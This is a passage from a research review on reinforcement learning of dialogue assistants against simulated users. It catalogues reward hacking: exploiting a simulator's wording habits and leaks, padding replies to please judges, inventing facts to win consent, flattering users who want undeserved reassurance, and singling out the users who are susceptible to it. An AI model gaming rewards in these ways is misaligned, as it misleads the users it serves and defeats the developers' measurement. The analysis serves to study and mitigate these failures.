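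A policy can game these rules if the simulated user gives away too much. In the guessing games, it could learn which phrasings make the user leak the answer. The discount also favours finishing quickly, and Qian and colleagues warn that a rushed assistant may not fully understand what the user wants.

### Consent as a recorded action

A simulated user can also record a decision instead of a feeling. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to phone potential car buyers and ask to add them as contacts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. In the test, GPT-5.5 played customers with detailed profiles. At each turn, it chose an action from a fixed list, including hanging up and confirming that the contact had been added. This action determined the outcome of the call, so nobody had to interpret the customer's words.

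Two annotators read 200 of these conversations without knowing what the simulator had recorded, and judged whether the customer had really consented. The simulator's record matched each annotator's judgment in 92% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 88%. Of the 91 conversations recorded as successes, both annotators saw consent in 80 and neither did in two.

This agreement applies to the test. During training, DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the calls, basing 80% of the reward on the outcome and 20% on individual turns. Using the recorded action as the reward instead would be a small change, and the check suggests that it would usually match what the customer said.

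The label would not show whether the customer had agreed for good reasons. A customer on the phone knows only what the seller says, and the simulator's instructions leave factual conflicts to a later audit, so a policy could win consent with invented facts. The results give some reason for concern. Before reinforcement learning, the larger sales model had a hallucination rate, which measures claims unsupported by the information it had, of 2.5%. After training, the rate was 8.5% to 13.5%, depending on the method. For the smaller model, it rose from 10.3% to more than 25% under two methods and fell slightly under a third. At that size, the method with the most successful calls also had the highest hallucination rate, 28.6%.

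### An added reward for learning about the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for finding out what kind of person the user is, because an assistant can't adapt to a user it knows nothing about. In the main experiment, the policy teaches a simulated student who prefers one of two ways of learning. After each turn, a separate classifier reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each preference. The program has access to the student's true preference.

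Let $p_t$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true preference after turn $t$. The added reward for that turn is $p_t - p_{t-1}$. Over a conversation of $T$ turns, the intermediate values cancel and the added rewards sum to $p_T - p_0$. If a good first question raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and the next four turns change nothing, the policy receives a total added reward of 0.4.

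Wan and colleagues also tried rewarding the level of accuracy at every turn. In the same example, the policy would earn 0.4 five times, or 2.0, and could earn more by continuing the conversation. Policies trained with this reward learned to prolong their conversations. In another version, they rewarded the classifier's certainty without checking whether the classifier was right. Some teachers then tried to make the student look like a particular type. In one example, the student asked for stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and blame it partly on the main reward, which ignored the student's preference.

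Rewarding improvement in accuracy removes both incentives, but it rewards only discovering the preference, not acting on it. In pairwise comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated this policy more personal than the ordinary one 75% of the time, but rated the ordinary policy higher on overall quality 60% of the time. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won on both measures. All of these accuracy-based rewards require knowing the user's true type, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible with real people.

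### Checking the database

Customer service tasks can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of retail and airline tasks in which an assistant talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or bookings. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. This check is strict about content. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), corrupting one database entry in a successful conversation lowered its score from 1 to 0.

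In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on these tasks, with GPT-4o as the customer. The policy receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with no credit for correct formatting or partial steps. Zhao and colleagues argue that this reduces reward hacking. Their argument is sound for flattery, because the customer's satisfaction can't alter the comparison.

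An assistant can still earn a reward by doing nothing. If a customer demands a refund that the rules forbid, the correct final database is identical to the initial one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an assistant that stopped immediately, without giving the customer any explanation, would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

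The original benchmark also requires certain facts to appear in the assistant's messages, such as how many items are in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement because it interfered with learning to use the tools. Their reward therefore doesn't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, and a policy could cancel the right booking, quote the wrong refund and still earn a reward of 1. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a check of the final state also ignores efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

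### Why the user still matters

A simulated user that does not assign the reward cannot hand out points directly, but its messages still determine which situations the policy meets and which of its habits succeed. Even in τ-bench, as *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) explains, the customer reveals more of the task as the conversation goes on, in words that a language model generates anew each time. A policy that learns to get these details from a customer played by GPT-4o may struggle with one who explains things differently.

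Qian and colleagues saw the size of this effect when they replaced the simulated user with people in two guessing games. The rules and policies stayed the same, but the larger policy's score in one game rose from 0.56 to 0.78. The people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, whereas the simulated user tended to answer "Yes", "No" or "Maybe".

The effect can also work against the policy. Besides the sales calls, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained policies on Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. Fixed rules count the points, so the reward doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A policy trained against a fixed Qwen model reached agreement with it in 89.7% of games, but in only 79.4% with GLM-5.2 and 59.6% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it had learned how to bargain with one partner. A policy trained against DeepSeek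 did about as well with GLM-5.2 as with DeepSeek, so the choice of training partner mattered.

Their remedy is to train both sides, each with its own reward, so that the partner keeps changing. Separate rewards are essential because when the seller and the customer in the sales task shared one, they developed habits that raised the reward without producing real sales success. Only 38% of test customers then agreed in at least one of three calls, compared with 89.6% under separate rewards.

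Wang, Cai and colleagues also trained a seller with three different models as customers, none of which changed during training. It succeeded with 64.2% of the test customers, while the sellers trained with a single fixed model succeeded with 78.8% and 84.6%. The researchers suggest that what the seller learned from one customer model interfered with what it learned from the others.

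## How a policy games a simulated user

A policy can raise its reward in at least four ways without helping anyone. It can learn wording that works on one particular model, exploit a simulated user who accepts or reveals too much, produce whatever the scoring model overrates, or give the user something they really want but that does them no good. Each needs a different remedy, and the last is possible even with a perfect simulation.

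### Predictable wording

A simulated user that runs on a single language model tends to answer similar messages in similar ways. During training, the policy tries many ways of asking for the same thing, and the algorithm reinforces the ones that work on that model. The policy can therefore learn phrasings that reliably get hints or approval from that model but have no effect on a real person.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket, but only if the new one arrives by Friday. The simulated customer mentions Friday in four conversations out of ten when the policy asks "Anything else?", and in nine out of ten when the policy writes "Please confirm all conditions". Conversations with the second phrase succeed more often, so training makes that phrase more likely. The policy has learned something useful if real customers respond the same way. But the phrase may work only because the simulator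 recites its instructions whenever the word "confirm" appears, while a real customer would write "yes, go ahead".

The policy can still exploit the simulator this way when a program checks the final database, because the simulated customer holds information that the policy needs. The policy also has many conversations in which to learn the simulator's habits. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), which trains customer service agents with this kind of check, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the user for 1,000 training steps with at least 64 conversations each. The exploit would be more direct in RLVER, where a phrase that reliably pleases the simulated user raises the reward even if the policy completes no task.

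The obvious countermeasure is to make the user less predictable, for example by raising the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words.

### Users who accept or reveal too much

Most simulated users are general-purpose models prompted to act as users. Developers often give them the correct solution so that they can react sensibly. These simulated users can mistakenly accept a bad answer or reveal the solution. When the user's reaction sets the reward, the policy can earn reward for a bad answer that the user accepts. If the user reveals the solution, the policy can earn reward by repeating it, even when a program checks the final answer.

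Leniency is a dangerous kind of error in a reward because the policy can learn to exploit it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared exact rewards with seven deliberately damaged checkers, none of them a simulated user. One overly lenient checker lowered the true reward in every replication, significantly in most, and a second lenient checker lowered it even more.

Several studies from 2026 found that simulated users are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that they are uniformly polite and supply more specific information, which creates an "easy mode" for the assistant. One simulator in that study, UserLM-8b, was trained on real users' messages but still gave nearly twice as many identifiers, such as order numbers, per turn as people did. Training on human text therefore does not by itself stop a simulator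 from saying too much. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of why simulated users fail to pass as human, information overload appeared in 78% to 87% of cases for Gemini and Doubao models. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the simulated customers stayed interested where the real customers had lost interest, though they were not too nice across the board. A seller trained with these simulated customers would rarely learn that pushing too hard can end a sale.

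Some newer models are less permissive. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's view. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both situations. In a smaller sample, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back on half of the challenges, while Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back on 13.5%, less often than real users did.

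Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It disputed 49% of the challenges that a judge model rated incorrect and 21% of those rated correct, while real users disputed 24% and 19%. Luna even corrected opinions it was supposed to hold. A policy would struggle to get an obvious error past such a user, but it might come to rely on corrections that real people don't supply. These differences between models support Huang's recommendation to check each simulator separately.

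#### A simulator trained to be less permissive

In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (May 2026), Wang, Yuan and colleagues tested whether a better simulated user produces a better policy. They argue that prompted simulators accept wrong answers and leak correct ones, and that a policy learns to exploit this instead of solving the task. Their remedy is a simulator fine-tuned on example conversations to write like a user.

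They first derive a limit on how much an inaccurate simulator can distort the results. Let $J_{\text{real}}$ and $J_{\text{sim}}$ be the total reward a given policy can expect with real and simulated users, $H$ the number of turns, and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward per turn. Let $\delta_i$ measure how differently the two kinds of user would respond at turn $i$. Then

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

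Early errors weigh more because they affect every later turn. If the error is the same at each turn, the sum is $28\delta$ for seven turns and $105\delta$ for fourteen, so doubling the length almost quadruples it. This sum is only an upper bound, and it is looser than necessary for the paper's own experiments, which give one reward at the end of each conversation. With a single final reward, the same reasoning gives a bound that grows only in proportion to the length.

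$\delta_i$ also depends on the policy. A simulator may respond realistically to ordinary replies but not to the strange ones the policy produces during training. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator may perform poorly on conversations unlike its training examples, and suggest continuing to train it with a reward for realism.

The experiments trained Gemma-3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, as the policy and used Qwen2.5-7B as the simulated user. In one task, the policy helped a user edit a document. Its reward was the final text's BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the text shares with a reference. In the other task, the policy helped a simulated student solve a hard mathematics problem, and its reward was 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In both tasks, the policy held 32 conversations of up to seven exchanges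 for each starting prompt. The test used 200 new cases per task, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (% correct) | Text written in editing (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3 | 2,470 |
| Fixed, recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0 | 3,090 |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3 | 4,000 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 91.5 | 2,270 |

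In editing, training with the prompted simulator made the policy worse than before training and much wordier. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the score slightly above the starting point and shortened the replies. In mathematics, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage of 2.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs with the prompted one.

In one of the mathematics problems, the task was to find where $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$ is defined. The untrained model merged the two constants into $x^2-19$ and repeated the mistake through 14 turns, although the user kept correcting it. The policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator treated the two roots separately and found that $x$ must be at least 5 or at most −5.

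The explanation for the poor editing result is less certain. A user who praises a bad edit can't raise the reward, because the reward depends only on the final text. Leaks are a more plausible cause, since a policy that learned to collect pieces of the reference text would do badly with a user who withholds them. The prompted simulator may also have simply been confusing to interact with. The experiments evaluated the trained policies but didn't measure how often each simulator accepted errors or leaked solutions, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

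A larger problem is that the fine-tuned simulator, which Wang, Yuan and colleagues present as grounded in human behaviour, was trained on 17,888 conversations in which a far larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the test and judged the mathematics answers. The policy trained with the fine-tuned simulator had therefore been trained with an imitation of the model used to test it, which may account for some of its lead. The study is good evidence that the choice of simulator can decide whether training helps or harms, but it provides no evidence about training on real users' messages or about how the policy would perform with people.

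### Biases of the scoring model

Even if a simulated user behaves realistically, the model that assigns the reward may overrate certain features of a reply, whether that model also plays the user or is a separate judge. The policy then produces more of those features with every user.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* gives clear examples of gaming, though the model being trained was a simulator rather than an assistant. Its task was to write what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. A three-billion-parameter judge compared each attempt with the person's real reply, scoring how similar the meaning was and how much of the reply's information the attempt included.

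The padding, repeated affirmations and needless questions mentioned earlier make sense given those criteria, because a longer reply on the same subject is more likely to contain what the real reply did. Some outputs listed several alternative replies in parentheses. A human reader would find this absurd, but it makes it more likely that one of them is right.

The judge's score rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, and to 1.8 when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Meanwhile, the model became worse at predicting people. The average log-probability it gave to the real replies, where higher is better, fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Two annotators compared 100 outputs from each model with the real replies. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, and the models trained with the judge won none.

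All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training. This is only mildly encouraging, because the model was trained against the weaker judge, and training against Opus might have produced tricks that work on Opus. Dropping the judge and rewarding the model for making the real human reply more probable was more successful, and raised its win rate to 49.75%. That solution suits the training of simulators, for which real human replies exist, but there is no record of the ideal reply to everything a user might say to an assistant.

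#### Penalties that follow the policy

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, a team centred on the health company Sword Health, look for reward hacks during training. Their main experiment trains a policy to act as a counsellor. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scores each reply.

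With this reward alone, the reward model's score rose throughout 200 training steps. On MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations scored from 1 to 6, the policy peaked at 3.69, then fell to 3.37. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Other habits also spread, such as asking several questions at once and offering the patient a menu of options. One such reply may be harmless, but a counsellor who talks this way in every session sounds formulaic.

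Multi-turn training alone did not stop the hacking. Baldo and colleagues next had the policy converse with a simulated patient, played by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, instead of writing one reply to a recorded conversation. Each conversation had up to four counsellor replies, and the reward was their average score. This could have helped because the policy had to continue from its own earlier replies, so the reward model could give a lower score to a policy that had already opened three times with "Okay". As before, though, MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward continued to climb, and some of the same habits returned.

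Their remedy, called Dynalize, adds penalties as new tricks appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and whether each scored above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for bad habits in the above-average replies, because training reinforces those habits. A habit must appear for at least two prompts, and a second check discards it if an existing penalty already covers it. Each round can add at most one penalty, written as a short rule.

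A smaller model then checks every reply against the current rules. If $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ the number of rules the reply breaks, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\,n.$$

Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once, while a plainer reply scores 1.0. Penalties for those two faults lower the first reply's score to 0.4, so training favours the plainer one. The system retires a rule once none of the sampled replies breaks it any more.

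| | Best MindEval score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |

Penalties raised the peak and reduced the later decline. They also helped in a creative writing task, where the final benchmark score was 60.5 out of 100 with penalties and 54.8 without them, and MindEval scores stayed high in the conversations with simulated patients. GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged these tests, so its scores could have favoured its own rules. However, two other judges' ratings of the same counselling conversations showed gaps at least as large.

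The method acts only after a habit has appeared. For example, replies beginning with "Okay" spread just as fast under Dynalize until a rule covered them. The method also depends on another model to classify the habit as bad.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 examples to its training data, each pairing a good reply with one that showed a known trick, and trained a new policy against the retrained model. The reward kept rising and the MindEval score fell again, this time mostly because of different habits. This is strong evidence that correcting a list of known biases does not make a learned reward safe, because the policy can exploit biases that nobody has listed yet.

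### Accurate reward for the wrong thing

Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper, had shouted at her colleague in front of the whole office, and her hidden intention was to hear that she had done nothing wrong. The policy tells her so, and her emotion score rises. The simulator is working correctly, since a real person with Dana's character and wishes might feel just as relieved. But the reply is false and may make it harder for her to repair the relationship.

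RLVER includes such users by design, and the reward goes up whether or not the reassurance they want is deserved. Their wish can be reasonable, since many people blame themselves for things they did not do and benefit from hearing that they are not at fault. But RLVER instructs the policy to improve its friend's mood, which gives it no reason to withhold undeserved reassurance.

Write $R_{\text{sim}}$ for the reward from the simulated user, $R_{\text{person}}$ for the satisfaction that a real person with the same wishes would report, and $V$ for how much the conversation really helped that person. The total error in the reward splits into two parts:

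$$R_{\text{sim}} - V = (R_{\text{sim}} - R_{\text{person}}) + (R_{\text{person}} - V).$$

Quirks of wording, excessive leniency and a scorer's odd preferences mostly belong to the first part, because real people would not reward them to the same degree. Better simulation shrinks that part but not the second, which comes from people rather than the simulator. The limit that Wang, Yuan and colleagues derived leads to the same conclusion. If $\delta_i$ is zero at every turn, real and simulated users give the policy exactly the same reward, so flattery that works on simulated users works equally well on real ones.

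More realistic simulated users could even make the problem worse. A crude simulator might react inconsistently to flattery, while an accurate one would teach the policy which compliments work best on particular people. A remedy has to change what earns the reward, either by changing the simulated users' preferences or by adding a judge that assesses whether the conversation did any good. An outside reader can notice flattery that a reward encourages. For example, Dynalize added rules against unearned reassurance and inflated praise in the conversations with simulated patients. Several experiments have since measured how training on users' approval affects validation and manipulation.

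The same kind of failure occurs outside dialogue. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained models in simulated regulatory systems and found that the models exploited loopholes in the rules, not quirks of the scoring model.

### One trick for every user

Designers of simulated users have mainly worried about users who are too alike. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to "homogeneous user preferences". Similar users can lead to reward hacking because all conversations update the same weights. If a compliment raises every user's score, replies with compliments tend to score higher in each group of conversations, and every group pushes the weights toward giving compliments.

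Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this effect in a model small enough that they could compute every answer's probability exactly. The task was 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with no simulated users. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Li and colleagues kept the number of accepted mistakes fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted mistake.

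Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different mistake, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model's true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same mistake, the share averaged 16% and accuracy reached only 84%. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters, which shows that it depends on shared weights.

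In a simplified version of their analysis, the push on a shared wrong answer has roughly the sign of

$$u - \bar V,$$

where $u$ is the fraction of problems that accept it and $\bar V$ is the average rate at which the model earns a reward. Applied to dialogue, $u$ would be the share of users on whom a trick works. A trick that works on 30% of users spreads while the policy succeeds less than 30% of the time, and then begins to lose ground to replies that work more widely. A trick that works on everyone has $u = 1$, which no success rate can exceed, so this pressure never turns against it.

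The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. When every simulated user made the same mistake, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% at the end of the ten runs, and in half the runs it was below the starting level. A higher learning rate made this universal mistake far more common. But at every learning rate where training was stable, the policy exploited widely shared mistakes more than rare ones.

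Varying the simulated users can prevent a trick from working only if the users respond to it differently. Baldo and colleagues trained their story-writing policy on 12,414 different prompts, but one reward model scored all the stories. By the end of training without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic". Similarly, five hundred personas with different jobs, ages and troubles could all reward compliments if the same model plays them all and tends to rate compliments highly.

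## Why varied users should make gaming harder

Wang and colleagues at Tencent present variety as a defence against tricks that work on every user. They write in their introduction that RLVER trains with "a wide range of user behaviors and conversation intents" to "alleviate reward hacking arising from homogeneous user preferences". The claim covers diversity in both behaviour and preferences. It is plausible, but RLVER's experiments do not test it.

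### The missing comparison

Testing whether varied users make gaming harder would require training two policies the same way, except that one talks with similar users and the other with varied ones. The July 2025 version of the paper reports no such comparison in its main text or appendices. All four variants in its main results trained with the same 500 users, so those results don't test the claim, which remains a reason for the design.

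The paper compares two kinds of simulated user that differ in strictness. The stricter kind never reveals its hidden intention and responds well only to replies that address it. When Wang and colleagues gave both kinds the same set of replies, 52.4% raised the default user's emotion score and 33.1% raised the stricter user's. For PPO with thinking, training with the stricter users produced a weaker policy, which scored 66.4 on the standard benchmark instead of 79.2. The whole pool of users was made stricter, so this result concerns difficulty rather than variety. The conference abstract by Wang and colleagues also reports a comparison of difficulty but not of variety.

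In RLVER, Wang and colleagues also added two training objectives, one of which encourages varied replies, to keep the policy from overfitting to the simulator's quirks. So even if the trained policies had been free of hacks, it would be unclear how much the range of users had contributed.

A later stress test, *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026), used 480 conversations in which simulated users gaslit the model, escalated or demanded unconditional validation. The PPO model with thinking scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size. This is good evidence that RLVER training carries over to less cooperative users within the same family of simulators. But the comparison included no model trained with uniform users, so it can't show that variety produced the gain either.

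### Why a trick should lose its advantage

The reasoning behind the claim is easy to reconstruct with invented numbers. Suppose a compliment earns 8 points from a user who wants praise and costs 2 points with anyone else, while a useful reply about the user's problem earns 5 points from everyone. If every user wants praise, compliments earn more than useful replies, and training favours them. In RLVER's pool, only 57 of the 500 users want praise. The average for a compliment is then

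$$\frac{57 \times 8 - 443 \times 2}{500} \approx -0.9,$$

which is far below 5. With these numbers, compliments would pay better than useful replies only if more than 70% of users wanted praise.

The calculation assumes that the policy treats everyone alike. A policy that can recognise the 57 users who want praise could flatter them and give the others useful replies, averaging about 5.3 points, which is more than it would get by being useful to everyone. Because GRPO compares conversations user by user, flattery would still earn a positive advantage in those 57 cases. Training with varied users would then reward the policy for identifying who is susceptible to flattery.

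How easily a policy could do this depends on what users reveal. RLVER's users may drop hints, and the policy has several turns to notice them. Shared weights make it harder, because an update that discourages compliments with most users may also make them rarer with the rest. The argument for variety is therefore stronger for crude habits that the policy applies to everyone than for tricks that it can aim at particular people.

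### What averaging removes

The same idea has a statistical form. Take some habit of the policy, such as ending every reply with a compliment. Each user's score for this habit differs from its real benefit by some error. Across many habits, suppose these errors average zero and have variance $s^2$ for each user, and that any two users' errors have correlation $r$. The average score over $N$ users then has error variance

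$$s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right].$$

Only the second term shrinks as the pool grows. If the errors are independent ($r = 0$), a pool of 500 users reduces the variance to $0.002\,s^2$. If $r = 0.6$, the same pool reduces it only to about $0.6\,s^2$. Ten users would reduce it to $0.64\,s^2$, so the other 490 lower it only slightly more.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the same formula for panels of language-model judges and trace it to survey statistics. They also convert it into an effective number of judges, $N/(1+(N-1)r)$. For simulated users, this is the number of independent users whose average would be equally reliable.

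| Correlation between users' errors | Error variance with 500 users | Equivalent number of independent users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.002\,s^2$ | 500 |
| 0.1 | $0.10\,s^2$ | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | $0.30\,s^2$ | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | $0.60\,s^2$ | 1.7 |

These correlations are illustrative, not measured from RLVER's users, but the table shows that even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of a large pool. Training never averages over all 500 users at once, but this makes little difference. A PPO update in RLVER uses a batch of 32, so the variance of the average error is $0.03\,s^2$ if errors are independent and $0.61\,s^2$ if their correlation is 0.6.

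Simulated users' errors can be correlated when each user's error has a part shared by all users, such as the underlying model's tendency to overrate compliments, and a part specific to that user, such as one persona's tendency to overrate sailing metaphors. Averaging across users removes the effect of the specific part but leaves the shared part.

A policy in training also looks for errors, which makes the shared part more dangerous than the variance alone suggests. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple kind of search that generates $K$ replies and keeps the one with the highest average score. If $v$ is the error variance of that average and the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality is at most

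$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

leaving aside any offset that is the same for every reply. With 100 replies, the limit is about $3.0\,s$ for a single judge, $0.14\,s$ for 500 independent judges and $2.4\,s$ for 500 judges with a correlation of 0.6. The correlated panel is therefore only a little harder to exploit than one judge.

Reinforcement learning differs from this search because the policy changes in response to earlier scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to searches that adapt, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and within the same bounds throughout. A policy that has learned where the errors are would probably break that condition, so the limit may be too optimistic for training.

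They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the judges' scores alone. If all the judges overrate a reply by the same amount, their scores are the same as if the reply were that much better. A designer who finds that 500 simulated users all like a policy therefore hasn't ruled out a trick that works on all of them. Detecting such a trick takes an outside check, such as a test with people or a task with a known answer.

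Averaging does not remove widely held wishes either, such as the wish for undeserved reassurance. The formula is also less suited to differences in preference in general, because it treats them as errors around one correct value. One user may rightly want advice and another a listener, and a good assistant should adapt to that difference rather than average over it.

### Randomised physics in robot training

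The closest precedent for varying how users behave is dynamics randomisation in robotics. A simulator never exactly matches a real robot's friction, weights and motor delays, so a policy that relies on the simulated values may fail on the real robot. Developers therefore change these values from one practice run to the next, and the policy has to learn movements that work across the whole range. If the real values lie inside that range, the movements should work on the real robot too.

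Suh and colleagues apply this thinking to dialogue, citing a 2018 paper on the technique by Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues. They think a policy trained only with a predictable prompted simulator may learn to handle a narrow set of conversations and then fail with people, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

The comparison works well for tricks of wording. If "Please confirm all conditions" gets a full answer from some simulated customers and an irritated one from others, the policy can't depend on the phrase. But an engineer can measure friction and choose a range around the result, while nobody has a similar scale for how people talk to an assistant. Five hundred personas might differ in age, job and mood but all be more cooperative than real people, who would then fall outside the range.

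The robot's reward also stays the same when the physics change. However much friction there is, the reward depends only on whether the arm moved the object to its target. In RLVER, the simulated user that varies also assigns the score. The robotics precedent therefore supports behavioural diversity when the reward is sound, but it is not evidence that variety can repair a bad reward.

### Ensembles of reward models

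Varying the scorer has a precedent in reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared ensembles with single reward models, using a separate "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. Ensembles almost always did better. However, when a quarter of the training labels were wrong and the program chose the highest-scoring of many replies, averaging the scores still led to overoptimisation, in which the ensemble's score rises while the gold score falls. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble, or subtracting a penalty when the scores differed, prevented this. In reinforcement learning, preventing it with these methods also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model.

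The cautious methods are hard to apply to simulated users. All the members of an ensemble score the same reply, so a program can take the lowest score, but each simulated user scores only its own conversation. Training then averages these scores' effects on the policy's weights, which resembles the plain average, the weakest of the three methods.

Some kinds of variety in an ensemble help more than others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one, the models had separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In the other, they differed only in the random seed for the later fine-tuning. Both ensembles beat a single model, but separate pretraining helped more. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes. Five hundred personas played by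 DeepSeek-V3 share both their pretraining and their fine-tuning and differ only in their instructions, so they should be a weaker defence than either ensemble.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It proves that if the reward models have no systematic bias, training with $n$ of them approaches the best achievable result at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The averaging formula gives the same rate for independent errors, since the typical size of an error is the square root of its variance. Adding more reward models does not remove the mistakes they share.

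*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using other models' evaluations of its solutions as the reward. With several evaluators instead of one, the reward rose more smoothly and accuracy improved at first. Later in training, accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising, just as it had with a single evaluator. The model had apparently found ways of writing solutions that all the evaluators rated highly. This suggests that varying simulated users may not prevent reward hacking either, though the evaluators in this experiment all judged one kind of task and had no differing preferences.

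### Varied partners in a cooking game

Researchers who work on cooperative games have studied how to prepare an agent for partners it has never met. Many use Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for each dish they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) found that agents trained with copies of themselves played very well together but much worse with a model that imitated human play. Agents trained with that model did better with it and, by a smaller margin, with real people, because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

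This is better evidence for realistic partners than for varied ones. Carroll and colleagues include population-based training, in which several agents learn together, among the methods that produce agents suited only to one another. Later researchers tried to cover the range of human play with more varied populations, for example by including partners from early, middle and late stages of training.

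Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the partners and the surroundings together. Their simpler test was a game in which two agents had to meet at one of two goals. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with varied partners. An agent trained by playing with itself in many layouts coped with new goals but did worse with a new partner. When both were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with both kinds of variety. In this game, variety protected agents mainly against the kind of change they had practised.

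In Overcooked, 73 people each played with six agents in two kitchens. The agent trained with varied partners and kitchens earned the most points, and the participants rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never practised in those two kitchens, unlike the agents trained only with varied partners. This is strong evidence that variety can help with real people, but variety may not explain the whole result. Zhang and colleagues also trained their agent to predict what would happen next in the game, and without this addition it did clearly worse with unfamiliar agents. An earlier team combined both kinds of variety with standard models and got poor results. A policy may therefore need extra help to learn from so much variety.

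The game resembles dialogue in that partners can develop shared habits. Two agents that always pass each other on the left are like a policy and a simulator that have settled on a phrase for exchanging information. The reward is different, because the game gives points for delivered dishes and a partner can't give points for flattery. The partners in these populations are also separately trained networks. Zhang and colleagues checked that they behaved differently, and found that in the same situation some tended to move left while others tended to turn to the cooking pot. A designer who writes 500 personas for one language model can't be sure that they behave differently without measuring how they act.

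### What the argument predicts

If variety works as its supporters expect, it should lower the reward during training but improve results with new users. A policy trained with similar users can earn reward through tricks that a varied pool would penalize, and that reward should disappear when the users change. A lower training reward alone does not show that variety works, because some users give low scores whatever the policy does, and a varied pool may simply be harder to learn from. Both policies therefore need to be tested with the same new users. If the policy trained with the varied pool does no better, variety has only made training harder.

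Variety should also help less when one model plays every user. Different personas may remove errors specific to particular personas, but they leave the model's underlying biases in place. Spreading the same personas over several unrelated models should therefore give more protection than adding personas to one model. The examiner should be a person or a model that was not used in training, since otherwise a shared weakness would inflate the test scores too. Mixing models can also cause problems, as it did for the car seller trained with three customer models.

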